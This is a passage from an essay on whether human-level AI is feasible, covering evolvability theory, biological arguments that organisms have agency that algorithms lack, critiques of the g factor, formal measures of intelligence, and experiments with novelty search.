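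Valiant, whose work in 1984 began the mathematical study of efficient learning from examples, later asked which mechanisms natural selection can produce with realistic populations in a realistic time. In *Evolvability* (2009) he treated evolution as a restricted form of learning. An organism meets conditions x, and an ideal function f gives the best response to each, written as +1 or −1. The organism's genome determines its actual response r(x). Its performance is

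Perf(r) = Σ D(x) f(x) r(x),

where D(x) is the probability of each condition. This is the share of correct responses minus the share of wrong ones, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

In each generation, the current genome has a limited number of possible mutants, and each mutant's performance is estimated from a limited number of experiences. If any mutants outperform the current genome by more than a small tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant about as good as the current genome replaces it. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any function in the class from any starting point, and the numbers of generations, mutants and experiences grow only moderately with the size of the problem.

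Suppose an animal should flee only when a shadow, a sound and a smell occur together, and that each occurs independently half the time. An animal that flees at every shadow is right 62.5 per cent of the time. One that flees only at a shadow and a sound together is right 87.5 per cent of the time, and one that requires all three is always right. Each added condition brings a clear benefit, so selection can find the rule in steps. Valiant proved that simple rules of this kind are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely.

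If the animal should instead flee when an odd number of certain signs are present, the problem is the parity game again. Every wrong choice of signs gives the right answer exactly half the time, however close it is to the correct choice, so selection cannot favour the closer ones. Parity is therefore not evolvable, although a learner that sees the individual examples can solve it with equations. Valiant showed that everything evolvable in his sense is also learnable from examples, but parity shows that the reverse is false.

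This gives the evolutionary argument some support. If human intelligence belongs to an evolvable class, then a learning method with moderate resources can also reach it, given the same kind of feedback. It also counters the claim that blind selection with finite resources could never find a complicated mechanism, since selection can find some of them when each step towards them is beneficial.

But this supports feasibility only if human intelligence belongs to an evolvable class, and it may not. The classes that Valiant proved evolvable are very simple. The history of life cannot settle the question, because evolvability requires reliable success and we have seen only one success, which may have been lucky. "Moderate" growth could still require nearly as much computation as rerunning evolution. The basic model also has a fixed ideal function, whereas the best response for a real animal changes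 as its predators, prey and rivals evolve. To apply the theory to human intelligence, someone would have to specify the ideal function and supply feedback on it, and nobody has yet done so.

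## Whether living organisms think in a way machines cannot

Some biologists think that no engineer can supply such a function from outside, because living things set their own goals. They are interested in organismic cognition, the way living things sense, learn and act as part of keeping themselves alive. In their view, even a bacterium has something that the largest language model lacks and that more data and computing power will not provide. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they accept that programs can model much of what an organism does, but they deny that such a model would be an agent in the way the organism is.

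### A cell that makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word autopoiesis for the way a living system continually produces and maintains itself. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains it with a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules. The proteins must fold into the right shape to work, and they fold properly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The membrane keeps that composition steady by controlling what enters and leaves, and it consists of molecules that the metabolism made. Every working part of the cell therefore depends on other parts to produce it and helps to produce others. Biologists call this organisational closure, although the cell still needs food and energy from outside.

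A candle flame also keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does not make any working parts. A car factory makes parts for cars but does not make its own parts.

Jaeger derives goals from this organisation. A cell that stops producing itself dies, so some conditions are good for it and others are bad. Its first goal, which nobody gave it, is to stay alive, and it acts on that goal, as when a bacterium swims towards food. Jaeger calls this natural agency, and he does not assume that the bacterium is aware of anything. A thermostat acts to keep a room at 20 degrees, but somebody else chose the temperature, and the thermostat will not die if the room gets cold.

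Having goals is also supposed to explain how an organism tells what matters. Its surroundings have indefinitely many features, and it has to respond to a few of them. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) call this selection "relevance realisation" in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. What is relevant depends on both the organism and its surroundings. A porpoise glides through water and benefits from a streamlined body. A paramecium, a single-celled creature a fraction of a millimetre long, may live in much the same liquid but has to drill through it, because water behaves like syrup at that size.

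Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms live in a large world and that every program operates in a small one, a distinction they borrow from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as a game of chess, someone has defined every possible situation in advance. In a large world, most problems are ill-defined, and the clues are scarce and often misleading.

### A screwdriver and a tin of paint

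Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use this picture of life to argue against AGI. Their argument is about affordances. An affordance is a possibility for action that an object or situation offers to a particular agent, so a flight of stairs affords climbing to an adult but not to a newborn baby. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A general intelligence must be able to find and exploit new affordances, as people do when they improvise a tool.
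2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another, because uses depend on goals, abilities and surroundings that keep changing.
3. An algorithm can work only with the kinds of object, property and relation that its designers defined, openly or by implication.
4. So no algorithm can find affordances that are new in this sense, although organisms can.
5. So AGI is out of reach within the current approach, in which AI consists of algorithms.

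By an algorithm they mean anything that a Turing machine can run, which includes neural networks.

Suppose you want to open a tin of paint and your only tool is a screwdriver. You can lever up the lid with it because the blade is thin and the shaft is stiff. You could also use it to wedge a door, scrape putty off a window, or check that a wall is upright by hanging it from a string, which requires only its weight. You can't work out all these uses from knowing that it turns screws, or even work out that it can check walls from knowing that it opens tins, because each use relies on different properties. Your goal determines which properties matter. Once the tin is open you can start painting, which gives you new goals and new uses for the things around you.

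A planning program given the same job relies on its designers' descriptions, which list each object's properties and each action's conditions and effects. The program will work out how to open the tin if they recorded that the screwdriver is thin and stiff, and that thin, stiff things can lever up lids, but not if they forgot to mention stiffness. They can add stiffness, but the program will still miss some other use that depends on another property they forgot. Roli and colleagues compare the program's world to Lego bricks, which fit together in a vast number of ways, but only through their studs. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can join and cut the bricks in ways that no rule about studs covers.

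This is a good argument against programs that rely on a hand-written description of the world. Researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense, and there was always more to add. But Roli and colleagues apply the argument to every possible algorithm, including those that learn.

### Listing uses and finding them

A program may be able to come up with uses for an object even if nobody can list them all in advance. Nobody can list all the sentences of English, yet a short program that joins sentences with "and" can keep producing new ones. A program could also, in principle, print every text of 200 characters, padding shorter ones with spaces. With 26 letters and a space there are about 10^286 such texts, so it would never finish. But one of them is "hang the screwdriver from a string to see whether the wall is upright", and others describe uses that nobody has thought of yet. The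 hard part is picking out the good suggestions in a reasonable time, which is a question of tractability, not of what algorithms can do in principle.

Some collections cannot be generated by any program. For example, mathematicians have proved that no program can print all and only the programs that run for ever. Roli and colleagues offer no such proof for their claim about affordances. They compare the claim with Gödel's theorem and cite the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that the organisation of a living thing "has no largest model". They take this to mean that some behaviour will always fall outside any existing model. But they also accept that someone can always extend the model to include that behaviour, although the extending would never end. People never finish extending their models either, so an engineer may be content with a machine that has the same limitation.

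People also often miss affordances. The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box and tack it up as a shelf. Many people failed to see this when the tacks were in the box, but did much better when the box was empty. For any program there may well be a use it will never find, but the same is probably true of any person. To show that organisms differ from algorithms, Roli and colleagues would need to identify a use that organisms can find and no program could, and they have not done so.

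Their other reason is that all algorithms operate deductively, so they can produce nothing that was not already in the premises. A computer does follow its instructions exactly, but the instructions may be to try something at random, see what happens and keep what works. The result then depends on the world as well as on the program.

Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, point to circuits designed by artificial evolution that exploit electromagnetic properties of the material they are built on. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described one case in 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm connected transistors on a real circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces its own regular signal, but one of the winning circuits was a radio that used the tracks on the board as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm selected circuits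 only by their scores and had no description of radio waves or aerials.

The affordance argument was supposed to show that an algorithm cannot discover an unlisted use for an object even when it has a goal, but here an algorithm discovered one. Roli and colleagues could correctly reply that Bird and Layzell chose the goal, but that is a different objection.

They consider a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and has sharp corners. But it can't know that these properties will matter and that being able to push the block to the left will not. If success requires several such discoveries in a row, and none of them brings the nut closer to opening, the robot has no improvement to follow and must rely on luck. This real difficulty is why selection fails at the parity game, but it applies to anything that starts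 from nothing, including an animal. A crow or a person starts with much inherited and learned knowledge about what tends to be useful, and a robot can start with some too. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind connected a robot arm to RT-2, a model they had trained partly on text and pictures from the web. When they asked it what could serve as an improvised hammer, it chose a rock.

Psychologists have long tested creativity by asking people for unusual uses of ordinary objects. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) gave this kind of test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, though the best human answers were as good or better. Yufei Tian and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models harder problems that required improvising with a few household items, and found that the models often proposed physically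 impossible solutions. Both studies tested models that are now old. Neither shows that a chatbot can discover a use nobody has thought of before, because the models were trained on text describing millions of uses that people had discovered.

Roli and colleagues anticipated the objection that some machines learn. They answer that the constraints of a system's algorithm and training still implicitly define what it can represent. It is hard to see what evidence could count against this answer. If a system finds a surprising use for a screwdriver, they can say that the use was implicit in its training. But a person's ideas may also be implicit in her genes, her experiences and the laws of physics. Unless Roli and colleagues can say beforehand which uses are implicit, their claim does not predict what machines will fail to do.

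Roli and colleagues also write that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions come from "the historicity of internal organization". A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, reads this phrase as an obscure way of saying "memory", which language models have in the form of gigabytes of trained weights. That is a fair reply to the sentence as written, but Roli and colleagues seem to mean that an organism's past states built the organism that now acts, and nothing like that is true of a language model.

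### Where the search for relevance stops

Jaeger and colleagues separately argue that relevance realisation, or working out which features of a situation to consider, cannot be an algorithm, because an algorithm needs a well-defined problem before it can start. To solve a problem by searching for an answer, you first have to decide what to consider. If you make that decision by searching too, you have to decide what to consider in that search, and so on without end. Mental shortcuts do not help, since you would still have to recognise which shortcut suits the situation.

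The regress does show that some responses must happen without an earlier search for what to consider. A bacterium responds to sugar without working out that sugar is relevant, because natural selection left it with receptors for some chemicals and not for others. Training can leave a neural network with ready-made responses in much the same way. For each word they process, modern language models calculate how much weight to give each earlier word, and they learn how to do this from examples. This is relevance in a narrow sense, and it often goes wrong, but it does not set off an infinite regress.

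Jaeger and colleagues could answer that natural selection is not an algorithm either, since living things create new possibilities that nobody could have specified in advance. They also hold that a network's training objective comes from its designers, so nothing is relevant to the network itself. The argument is again about whether the goals belong to the network or to its designers.

### Whether an imitation is enough

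Jaeger's paper on mimicry applies the biological argument to language models and argues that they are not agents, for three reasons. First, they do not manufacture themselves, so they have no goals of their own and always act on behalf of somebody else. Second, they are software, which engineers deliberately keep separate from hardware, whereas a cell's genes code for the molecules that read them. Third, they exist in a small world of formatted data that they can never get beyond. He concludes that they imitate intelligence, and he proposes renaming the field of artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry".

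He thinks the present approach will almost certainly fail to produce an agent, but he does not rule out artificial agency or engineering intelligence by some other route. He says artificial agency would take major new concepts and radical innovations in materials and computer architecture, none of which is in sight. The materials would have to be flexible enough for a system to build its own hardware. He accepts that programs can already reproduce the circular pattern of autopoiesis in the abstract, as in simulated grids whose patterns copy themselves. If anyone ever creates AGI, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

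Roli and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to "the current algorithmic frame of AI research" and suggest that engineers might get past it by building robots out of living cells. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) are even more careful in *Genealogies of organizational closure*. They call organisational closure non-computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure fully captures how a living thing produces the conditions of its own existence, and they present this as an interpretation. In 2022 Roli and his co-authors had written that some of the behaviour of organisms is not computable. The 2026 claim is about how organisms are organised, and it does not rule out simulating them, even with a program that behaves just as they do.

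Only a limit on performance would count against the strong AI claim. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that experiments might not be able to distinguish a real agent from a good enough imitation, and they admit that their argument might then have no practical importance. They reply that agency explains more about organisms, including how they repair themselves, than an account of their inputs and outputs. That may be a good reason for biologists to keep the concept, but Roli and colleagues do not identify anything that the imitation would fail to do.

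Jaeger predicts that algorithms may beat people at well-defined tasks but cannot compete where problems are ill-defined, information is ambiguous or common sense is needed. Chatbots now deal with vague requests every day, and they can usually explain a pun or ask which of two things a user meant. They still misread situations that would be obvious to a child. This looks more like a narrowing gap than a fixed limit, and the chatbots' successes still count as performance even if they are mimicry.

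His point about goals is harder to dismiss. People give an AI system its task, and any intermediate steps it works out by itself serve that task. Perhaps a system that needs nothing will always be worse at noticing which problems are worth solving. In *Narrow and general intelligence*, Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) report that many of them think the broad scope of human intelligence comes from the need to keep the body in balance. One way to investigate this is to give machines needs. In one project they review, researchers built a simulated animal that had to keep warm and hydrated while it moved around a virtual enclosure, and it balanced the two even under stress. In another, an evolving network learned to forage and to balance a pole on a cart. Markose and colleagues object that learning such preassigned tasks is a long way from choosing one's own goals. These experiments are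 too simple to show whether having needs makes a machine more intelligent, but they show that people can study the question by building such systems.

### Parasites in a computer's memory

If the affordance argument is sound, it should also rule out artificial life in software, meaning programs that evolve as freely as living things do. Roli and colleagues accept this and treat the record of attempts to write such programs as evidence for their view.

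In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program called Tierra, in which short pieces of code copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. He started it with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions, which Ray had not designed, soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. In a later system called Avida, programs earn extra running time by performing logical operations. Richard Lenski and colleagues reported in 2003 that 23 of 50 populations evolved the most complex operation rewarded. When the researchers stopped rewarding the simpler operations, none of 50 populations evolved it.

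Roli and colleagues say that such simulations always get stuck at some level of complexity, and that nothing in them goes beyond what their designers implicitly built in. No simulation has come anywhere near the inventiveness of life on Earth, and the Avida results show how much can depend on rewards that the designers chose. But the parasites in Tierra look like a new affordance, because one program's code became a tool for another, a use Ray had not listed. Roli and colleagues would call it a new combination of things that were already there, but that description also applies to biological innovations such as wings, which are new combinations of atoms.

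Programs' lack of agency may explain why software worlds stall, but so may the worlds' small size. A few thousand programs in a computer's memory have far less to interact with than the bacteria in a spoonful of soil, and nobody has run a simulation large enough to separate the two explanations.

The argument does not apply to artificial life built from chemicals, because it would not be an algorithm. *The Hidden Charm of Life* raises the possibility that robotics and AI will produce something life-like, such as a machine that copies itself with slight variations, before synthetic biologists succeed with cells.

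### Robots made of frog cells

Biologists disagree about whether organisms are machines. According to *The Organism as a System*, which draws on the work of the biologist Paul Weiss, the separation of software from hardware does not apply to organisms, because no single part directs the others. *Bacteria as computers making computers* supports the opposing view that cells are systems for managing information.

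Bongard, a roboticist, and Levin, a biologist, think no line separates living things from machines, though both sides are looking for one. They agree that living things are unlike the familiar computer, which carries out a programmer's instructions one after another. But engineers now make many other kinds of machine. Some materials compute and learn without separate software, and algorithms, rather than people, design some machines. Bongard and Levin list supposed differences between living things and machines, such as that living things evolve while people make machines, and give a counterexample to each.

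Their best example is the xenobot, which they helped to create and which is hard to classify as either an organism or a machine. In 2020 they and their colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to test thousands of body shapes in a simulation, then built some of the best designs from the skin and heart-muscle cells of frog embryos. These xenobots were less than a millimetre across, and some crawled over the bottom of a dish. The following year the team found that groups of xenobots could sweep loose cells into piles, which grew into new xenobots.

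In their view, whether a living thing is a computer has no single correct answer. Calling it one is a metaphor, which is good to the extent that it helps someone predict and control the thing better than rival metaphors do. The same object can also perform different computations for different observers, as a spider's web both catches prey and carries vibrations that the spider uses to sense what is happening. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, Levin rejects both the view that organisms are machines and the view that they are fundamentally different. He writes about the goals of cells and also about reprogramming cells.

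These examples make it hard to argue that nothing can be both engineered and alive, but they don't show that a language model has what a bacterium has. There are many intermediate cases between living and nonliving things, but the two still differ, and a language model may be far from the living end of the range. The xenobots also got their metabolism from frogs, so they are evidence that people can put living cells to new uses, but much weaker evidence that a program could do without the cells.

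Functionalists have a different reply, which does apply to programs. They hold that a mental state is defined by the part it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Critics of AI often say that a simulated hurricane does not make anyone wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really does add. The question is then whether intelligence is more like rain or addition. Metabolism seems to be like rain, since a simulated cell digests nothing, but problem solving seems more like addition, since a proof can be correct whether a mathematician or a simulation of one produced it. If so, Jaeger can be right that a simulation of life is not alive and still be wrong that a simulation of intelligence is only an imitation.

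A simulation of consciousness might not be conscious, just as simulated rain doesn't make anything wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) concludes that artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trends, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, so even if he is right, an unconscious machine might be able to do everything a person can.

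### What biologists know about a single cell

The biological case relies heavily on simple organisms, some of which biologists understand much better than others. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a new, random direction. It compares the concentration of a chemical over the last second or so with that over the few seconds before, and tumbles less often when conditions are improving. Biologists know which receptors and proteins are responsible, and how small chemical changes to the receptors act as a short memory. Computer models reproduce much of this behaviour. Jaeger uses the bacterium's ability to tell food from poison as an example of how even the simplest organism deals with relevance, but in this case people can write down how the cell does it.

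Slime moulds are single cells that can grow to the size of a hand. In 2010 Atsushi Tero and colleagues laid out food in the pattern of the cities around Tokyo, and a slime mould connected the pieces with a network about as efficient and robust as the real railway. Tero's team reproduced the result with a simple rule under which tubes that carry more fluid get thicker.

Other behaviour remains unexplained. *Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped cell that lives in ponds. If something keeps irritating it, it may bend away, then reverse the beating of the tiny hairs around its mouth, then contract, and finally detach and swim away. Herbert Jennings described this more than a century ago, and researchers at Harvard confirmed in 2019 that the cell tends to try the milder responses first. Nobody knows how a cell without neurons keeps track of what it has already tried.

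Biologists also can't yet fully explain how even the simplest cell keeps itself alive. In 2016 the Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in a laboratory. At the time the researchers did not know what 149 of those genes did, though later work has explained some of them.

This ignorance is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that present neural networks contain everything important about natural cognition, but it is no reason to think that what biologists can't yet explain is beyond any algorithm. Biologists once couldn't explain how *E. coli* swims either, and they went on to find a mechanism that a computer can simulate.

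We also do not know how much of what cells do matters for general intelligence. If an intelligent system has to maintain itself as a cell does, then building one may be at least as hard as building a cell from scratch, which nobody has done. If it doesn't, engineers can ignore most of this biology. Programs without metabolism already write software and prove theorems, which suggests that these abilities, at least, do not require a living body. But the programs learned these abilities from the work of living people, so their success does not show that a system without needs could have developed them by itself.

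## Whether the traits that make up intelligence can be identified and optimised

An optimisable trait is one that people can identify, measure and increase through a search or training process. Milk yield qualifies because dairy farmers can weigh what each cow gives and get more by breeding from the best cows. It is less clear that intelligence is optimisable. Builders may be unable to define or measure it. They also need an objective, a score for the search to increase, and the obvious objective may not lead to intelligence. But they might find an objective that works without agreeing on what intelligence is.

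### What natural selection rewarded

Natural selection produced intelligence without a definition of it, because it favoured whatever led to reproduction. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2015) writes that selection kept a program in the brain only to the extent that the behaviour it guided produced descendants. Selection also acted on these programs together, since an animal survives or dies with its whole brain.

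Better learning can be a disadvantage. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies in conditions that favoured those avoiding laying eggs on a food that had tasted bitter some hours earlier. From about the fifteenth generation, the flies were clearly better at this. But in 2003 the researchers reported that their larvae competed less well when food was scarce. Natural selection may therefore often work against better learning, though people can breed for at least one kind of it.

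An ability that people have may not have been selected for in its own right. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticised fellow biologists for dividing organisms into traits and inventing a use to explain each one. The spandrels are the tapering triangles between the arches that hold up the dome of St Mark's in Venice. A dome on rounded arches always leaves such gaps, and artists filled these with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them.

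Gould and Lewontin use the human chin as an example of a badly chosen trait. It results from the growth of two regions of the jaw, one of which holds the teeth. Biologists who treat the chin as a separate trait end up explaining its origin in the opposite way to most experts at the time. Brains can also change without selection for intelligence. Gould and Lewontin cite experiments in which breeding mice only for body size also changed their brain size, which grew roughly as body size to the power 0.35. At that rate, doubling body size makes the brain about 27 per cent bigger.

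Reading is probably a spandrel, a by-product of abilities that evolved for other reasons. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors could not read until much more recently, so natural selection can hardly have shaped the brain for reading. The same may be true of mathematics and many other abilities that people would want in an intelligent machine.

If general intelligence is like the chin, a builder may find neither a part of the brain that contains it nor a pressure that selected for it. But spandrels also show that a useful feature can appear without being selected for, so builders might get intelligence as a by-product of something easier to specify.

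Gould and Lewontin's paper can't show which of these is right for intelligence. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould argues only against the idea that selection explains everything about the form of organisms. Biologists also disagree about how fair Gould and Lewontin's attack was. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, called his commentary on it a critique of a rhetorical programme.

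### One number for many tests

Psychologists' candidate for the trait is a general factor, now called *g*. At the start of the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that students who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and suggested that a general factor contributed to all of their marks. Psychologists estimate *g* with factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few numbers that describe most of the variation.

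The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that this method finds a general factor in any set of tests whose scores rise and fall together, whatever the reason. He simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities and gave them 11 tests. Each test drew on a different mixture of several hundred abilities, with some overlap between tests. A single factor described 47.8 per cent of the variation in scores, although the simulation included no general ability. The average over a thousand repetitions was 29 per cent, and Shalizi gives about a third as typical of real intelligence tests.

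Defenders of *g* sometimes point out that it is partly heritable. Shalizi replies that the sum of someone's height and the amount of fat in their blood would also be heritable, but still meaningless.

Shalizi grants that none of this proves that *g* is unreal. He compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which might show the right time but gives no evidence of it. The philosopher Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, similarly argues that the evidence does not settle which unobserved causes lie behind the scores. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *g a statistical myth*, calls on Shalizi to offer a believable theory of thinking that fits the data without anything like *g*. Shalizi does mention one possibility, a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues in which separate abilities help each other develop, so the scores are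 correlated even though nothing like a general ability causes them.

Even if *g* is real, it may not be what an engineer needs, because it describes how people differ, and what makes people intelligent may be something nearly all of them share. Having two legs, for example, explains almost none of the difference between fast and slow runners, but a running robot would still need legs.

Machines show a similar pattern, and we know more about its cause. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single component described about 80 per cent of the variation in language models' scores on standard tests. Models that have more adjustable numbers and train on more text do better at almost everything. Engineers can increase this common cause, but it is an amount of training rather than a faculty that anyone has located inside the models.

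### Success in every computable world

A definition for machines should not depend on comparisons between people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to capture what many informal definitions have in common, which is success at reaching goals in a wide range of environments. This is the measure that Landgrebe and Smith rejected because it fixes each environment in advance:

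Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The agent π is a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. Each environment μ responds to those actions with observations and rewards, and the sum covers every environment that a program can simulate. As before, V is the agent's expected reward, and K is the length of the environment's shortest description, here in bits. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. The total Υ(π) lies between 0 and 1.

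Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting also has the odd effect of making complex worlds count for very little. If the shortest description of a world with people in it took 1,000 bits, that world's weight would be about 10^−301, and an agent's success or failure there would hardly affect its score. A defender can answer that an agent needs general learning methods to do well in so many different environments, and that these methods should also help in ours. That is plausible, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

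Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can keep getting closer to the true value, but nobody can tell how close they are. Legg and Veness instead sampled short random programs to serve as environments and averaged the rewards that several simple learning programs earned in them. An engineer could use a sample like this as an objective without knowing the exact value.

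The choice of programming language is a more serious difficulty. K depends on the language used to write the descriptions, and a world that is simple in one language may be complicated in another. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that, with a suitably chosen language, any computable agent can score close to the maximum or the minimum. They concluded that the measure is subjective. Someone still has to decide which environments matter, though a universal measure was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

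### How quickly a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because you can buy it with practice. If one student passes an exam after an hour's study and another passes after memorising every past paper, their marks do not show who learns better. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out some weights, his formula is the average over a range of tasks of

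(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system knew before it started the task, and experience is the information it received while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond what the system could have got from practice. A chess program with a huge library of openings and millions of games of practice gets little credit for playing well. Chollet defines these quantities using the same idea of a shortest program that Legg and Hutter use, so nobody can calculate them exactly either.

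Chollet thinks intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks and, unlike Legg and Hutter, does not aim for a universal measure. He thinks people should compare general AI with human beings and give it similar priors. This avoids having to weight every possible world, but it requires an account of what people know at birth, and psychologists disagree about that.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, supports the definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence is efficient learning. Experienced doctors, for example, use a great deal of intelligence without learning anything new. The definition also separates two aims a builder might have, matching human skills and learning efficiently. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion pieces of text, while a child of 13 has typically heard fewer than 100 million words. A machine that needed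 all that text to match a person's skills would learn much less efficiently than a child, but it could satisfy the strong AI claim if it could do everything the person can. It would need to learn efficiently when it faced a task its training had not covered.

### Intelligence as staying alive

Some critics say all these measures no longer reflect what intelligence is for. The philosopher Oisin Deery takes this view in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*. As noted earlier, he also claims there that builders cannot currently give machines an equivalent of a species' survival needs, whether the machines follow written rules, learn from data or combine the two.

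In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) goes further and defines intelligence in biological terms as the ability to survive. On this view, an intelligence suited to every environment makes little sense, because every living species is already smart enough for its own. Like Jaeger, Bruiger thinks that a program without needs has no goals of its own, and he concludes that it displays only its designers' intelligence. He doubts that engineers can recreate an organism's dependence on its surroundings, and advises them to build tools instead.

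Survival is a poor guide to what AI developers want, though it is easier to observe than intelligence. Bacteria have survived for billions of years, so by this standard they are at least as intelligent as people. Bruiger accepts that all living things count as intelligent. But making a machine as hardy as a bacterium would do little to help it prove theorems, and the definition gives no reason to call a machine that proves theorems a failure at that task.

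Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, offers a less extreme definition: an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment creatively, on its own behalf, in almost any situation it meets there. This excludes an organism that survives by repeating a few fixed responses. Minai adds that what the agent maximises may be arbitrarily complex and hidden even from the agent. If so, nobody could write the objective down, but a builder might still produce such an agent.

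*A Matter of Time* (2026) tries to combine survival with Chollet's idea. Its measure divides the gain in a system's competence by the data, energy, development and time the gain required, then multiplies the result by how well the system kept itself going meanwhile. A stricter version counts improvement only while the system meets a declared standard of viability. Someone has to choose that standard, and it is not obvious what it should be for a program that runs on a company's servers.

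### Arguing without the word

These disagreements matter less if the argument for AI can do without the concept of intelligence. Chalmers shows how to remove it from his argument that intelligent machines would build still more intelligent ones. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, *G* and *H*, each of which people can compare between systems. *G* helps a system create systems with more *G*, as the ability to write programs might. *H* is a capacity people care about that rises with *G*, perhaps some kind of reasoning.

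Evolution produced creatures that can plan journeys, learn languages and prove theorems. A defender of the evolutionary argument can claim that people will build machines with these abilities, and test for each one separately, without saying what the abilities have in common. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can define intelligence. People likewise compared aircraft by speed, range and load without needing a general measure of flying ability.

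One drawback, which Chalmers points out, is that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Someone who can pass a medical exam can nearly always tell when a patient has misunderstood a question, but a program that passes the exam might not be able to. Chalmers replies that the correlations need to hold only for some type of system that people can build.

A list of abilities also leaves out tasks that nobody has thought of yet, and dealing with those is a large part of what people mean by *general* intelligence. The problem shrinks as the list grows. If a machine could do every existing job that people do by thinking, few would reject the strong AI claim just because the machine might fail at next year's jobs.

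### Robots that ignored the goal

Rewarding progress towards a goal may be the wrong way to reach it, even when people know exactly what the goal is and can measure it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks and bred from the best. In the usual version, a robot scored higher the closer it was to the exit when its time ran out.

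In the other version the score ignored the exit. The program compared the place where each robot finished with the places where others had finished, and rewarded robots for ending up far from them. For a behaviour *x*, the score was the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours, μ_1 to μ_k, among current and past behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i).

Lehman and Stanley call this novelty search. The program checked whether any robot had reached the exit, but used the result only to determine when to stop.

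On the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, and rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness was no better than having no objective. The maze had dead ends that came close to the exit, and robots that entered them scored well. To reach the exit from there, they first had to move away from it, which lowered their score. On an easier maze both methods always worked, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for rewarding closeness.

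Intelligence may well be a deceptive goal of this kind. If someone had scored animals for abstract reasoning 500 million years ago, they would all have scored zero, so the worm-like ancestors of humans would have had no advantage. The steps that later mattered for intelligence did not look like intelligence at the time. Lehman and Stanley suggest that the more ambitious the goal, the more likely the obvious objective is to mislead.

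They also found a limit to their method. When they removed two of the outer walls, robots could wander into the empty space outside and earn rewards for finishing in ever more distant spots. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in 2. The space of possible minds is much more like the open maze than the walled one, so looking only for new behaviour could go on for ever without finding an intelligent mind.

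Novelty search still requires the builder to choose what to measure. Lehman and Stanley judged how new a robot's behaviour was by its finishing position, knowing that the task was to reach a place. When they recorded up to 200 positions along each robot's route instead, the method worked about as well, so the choice need not be very precise. But for intelligence, nobody knows which differences in behaviour are worth rewarding.

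### Abilities that nobody specified

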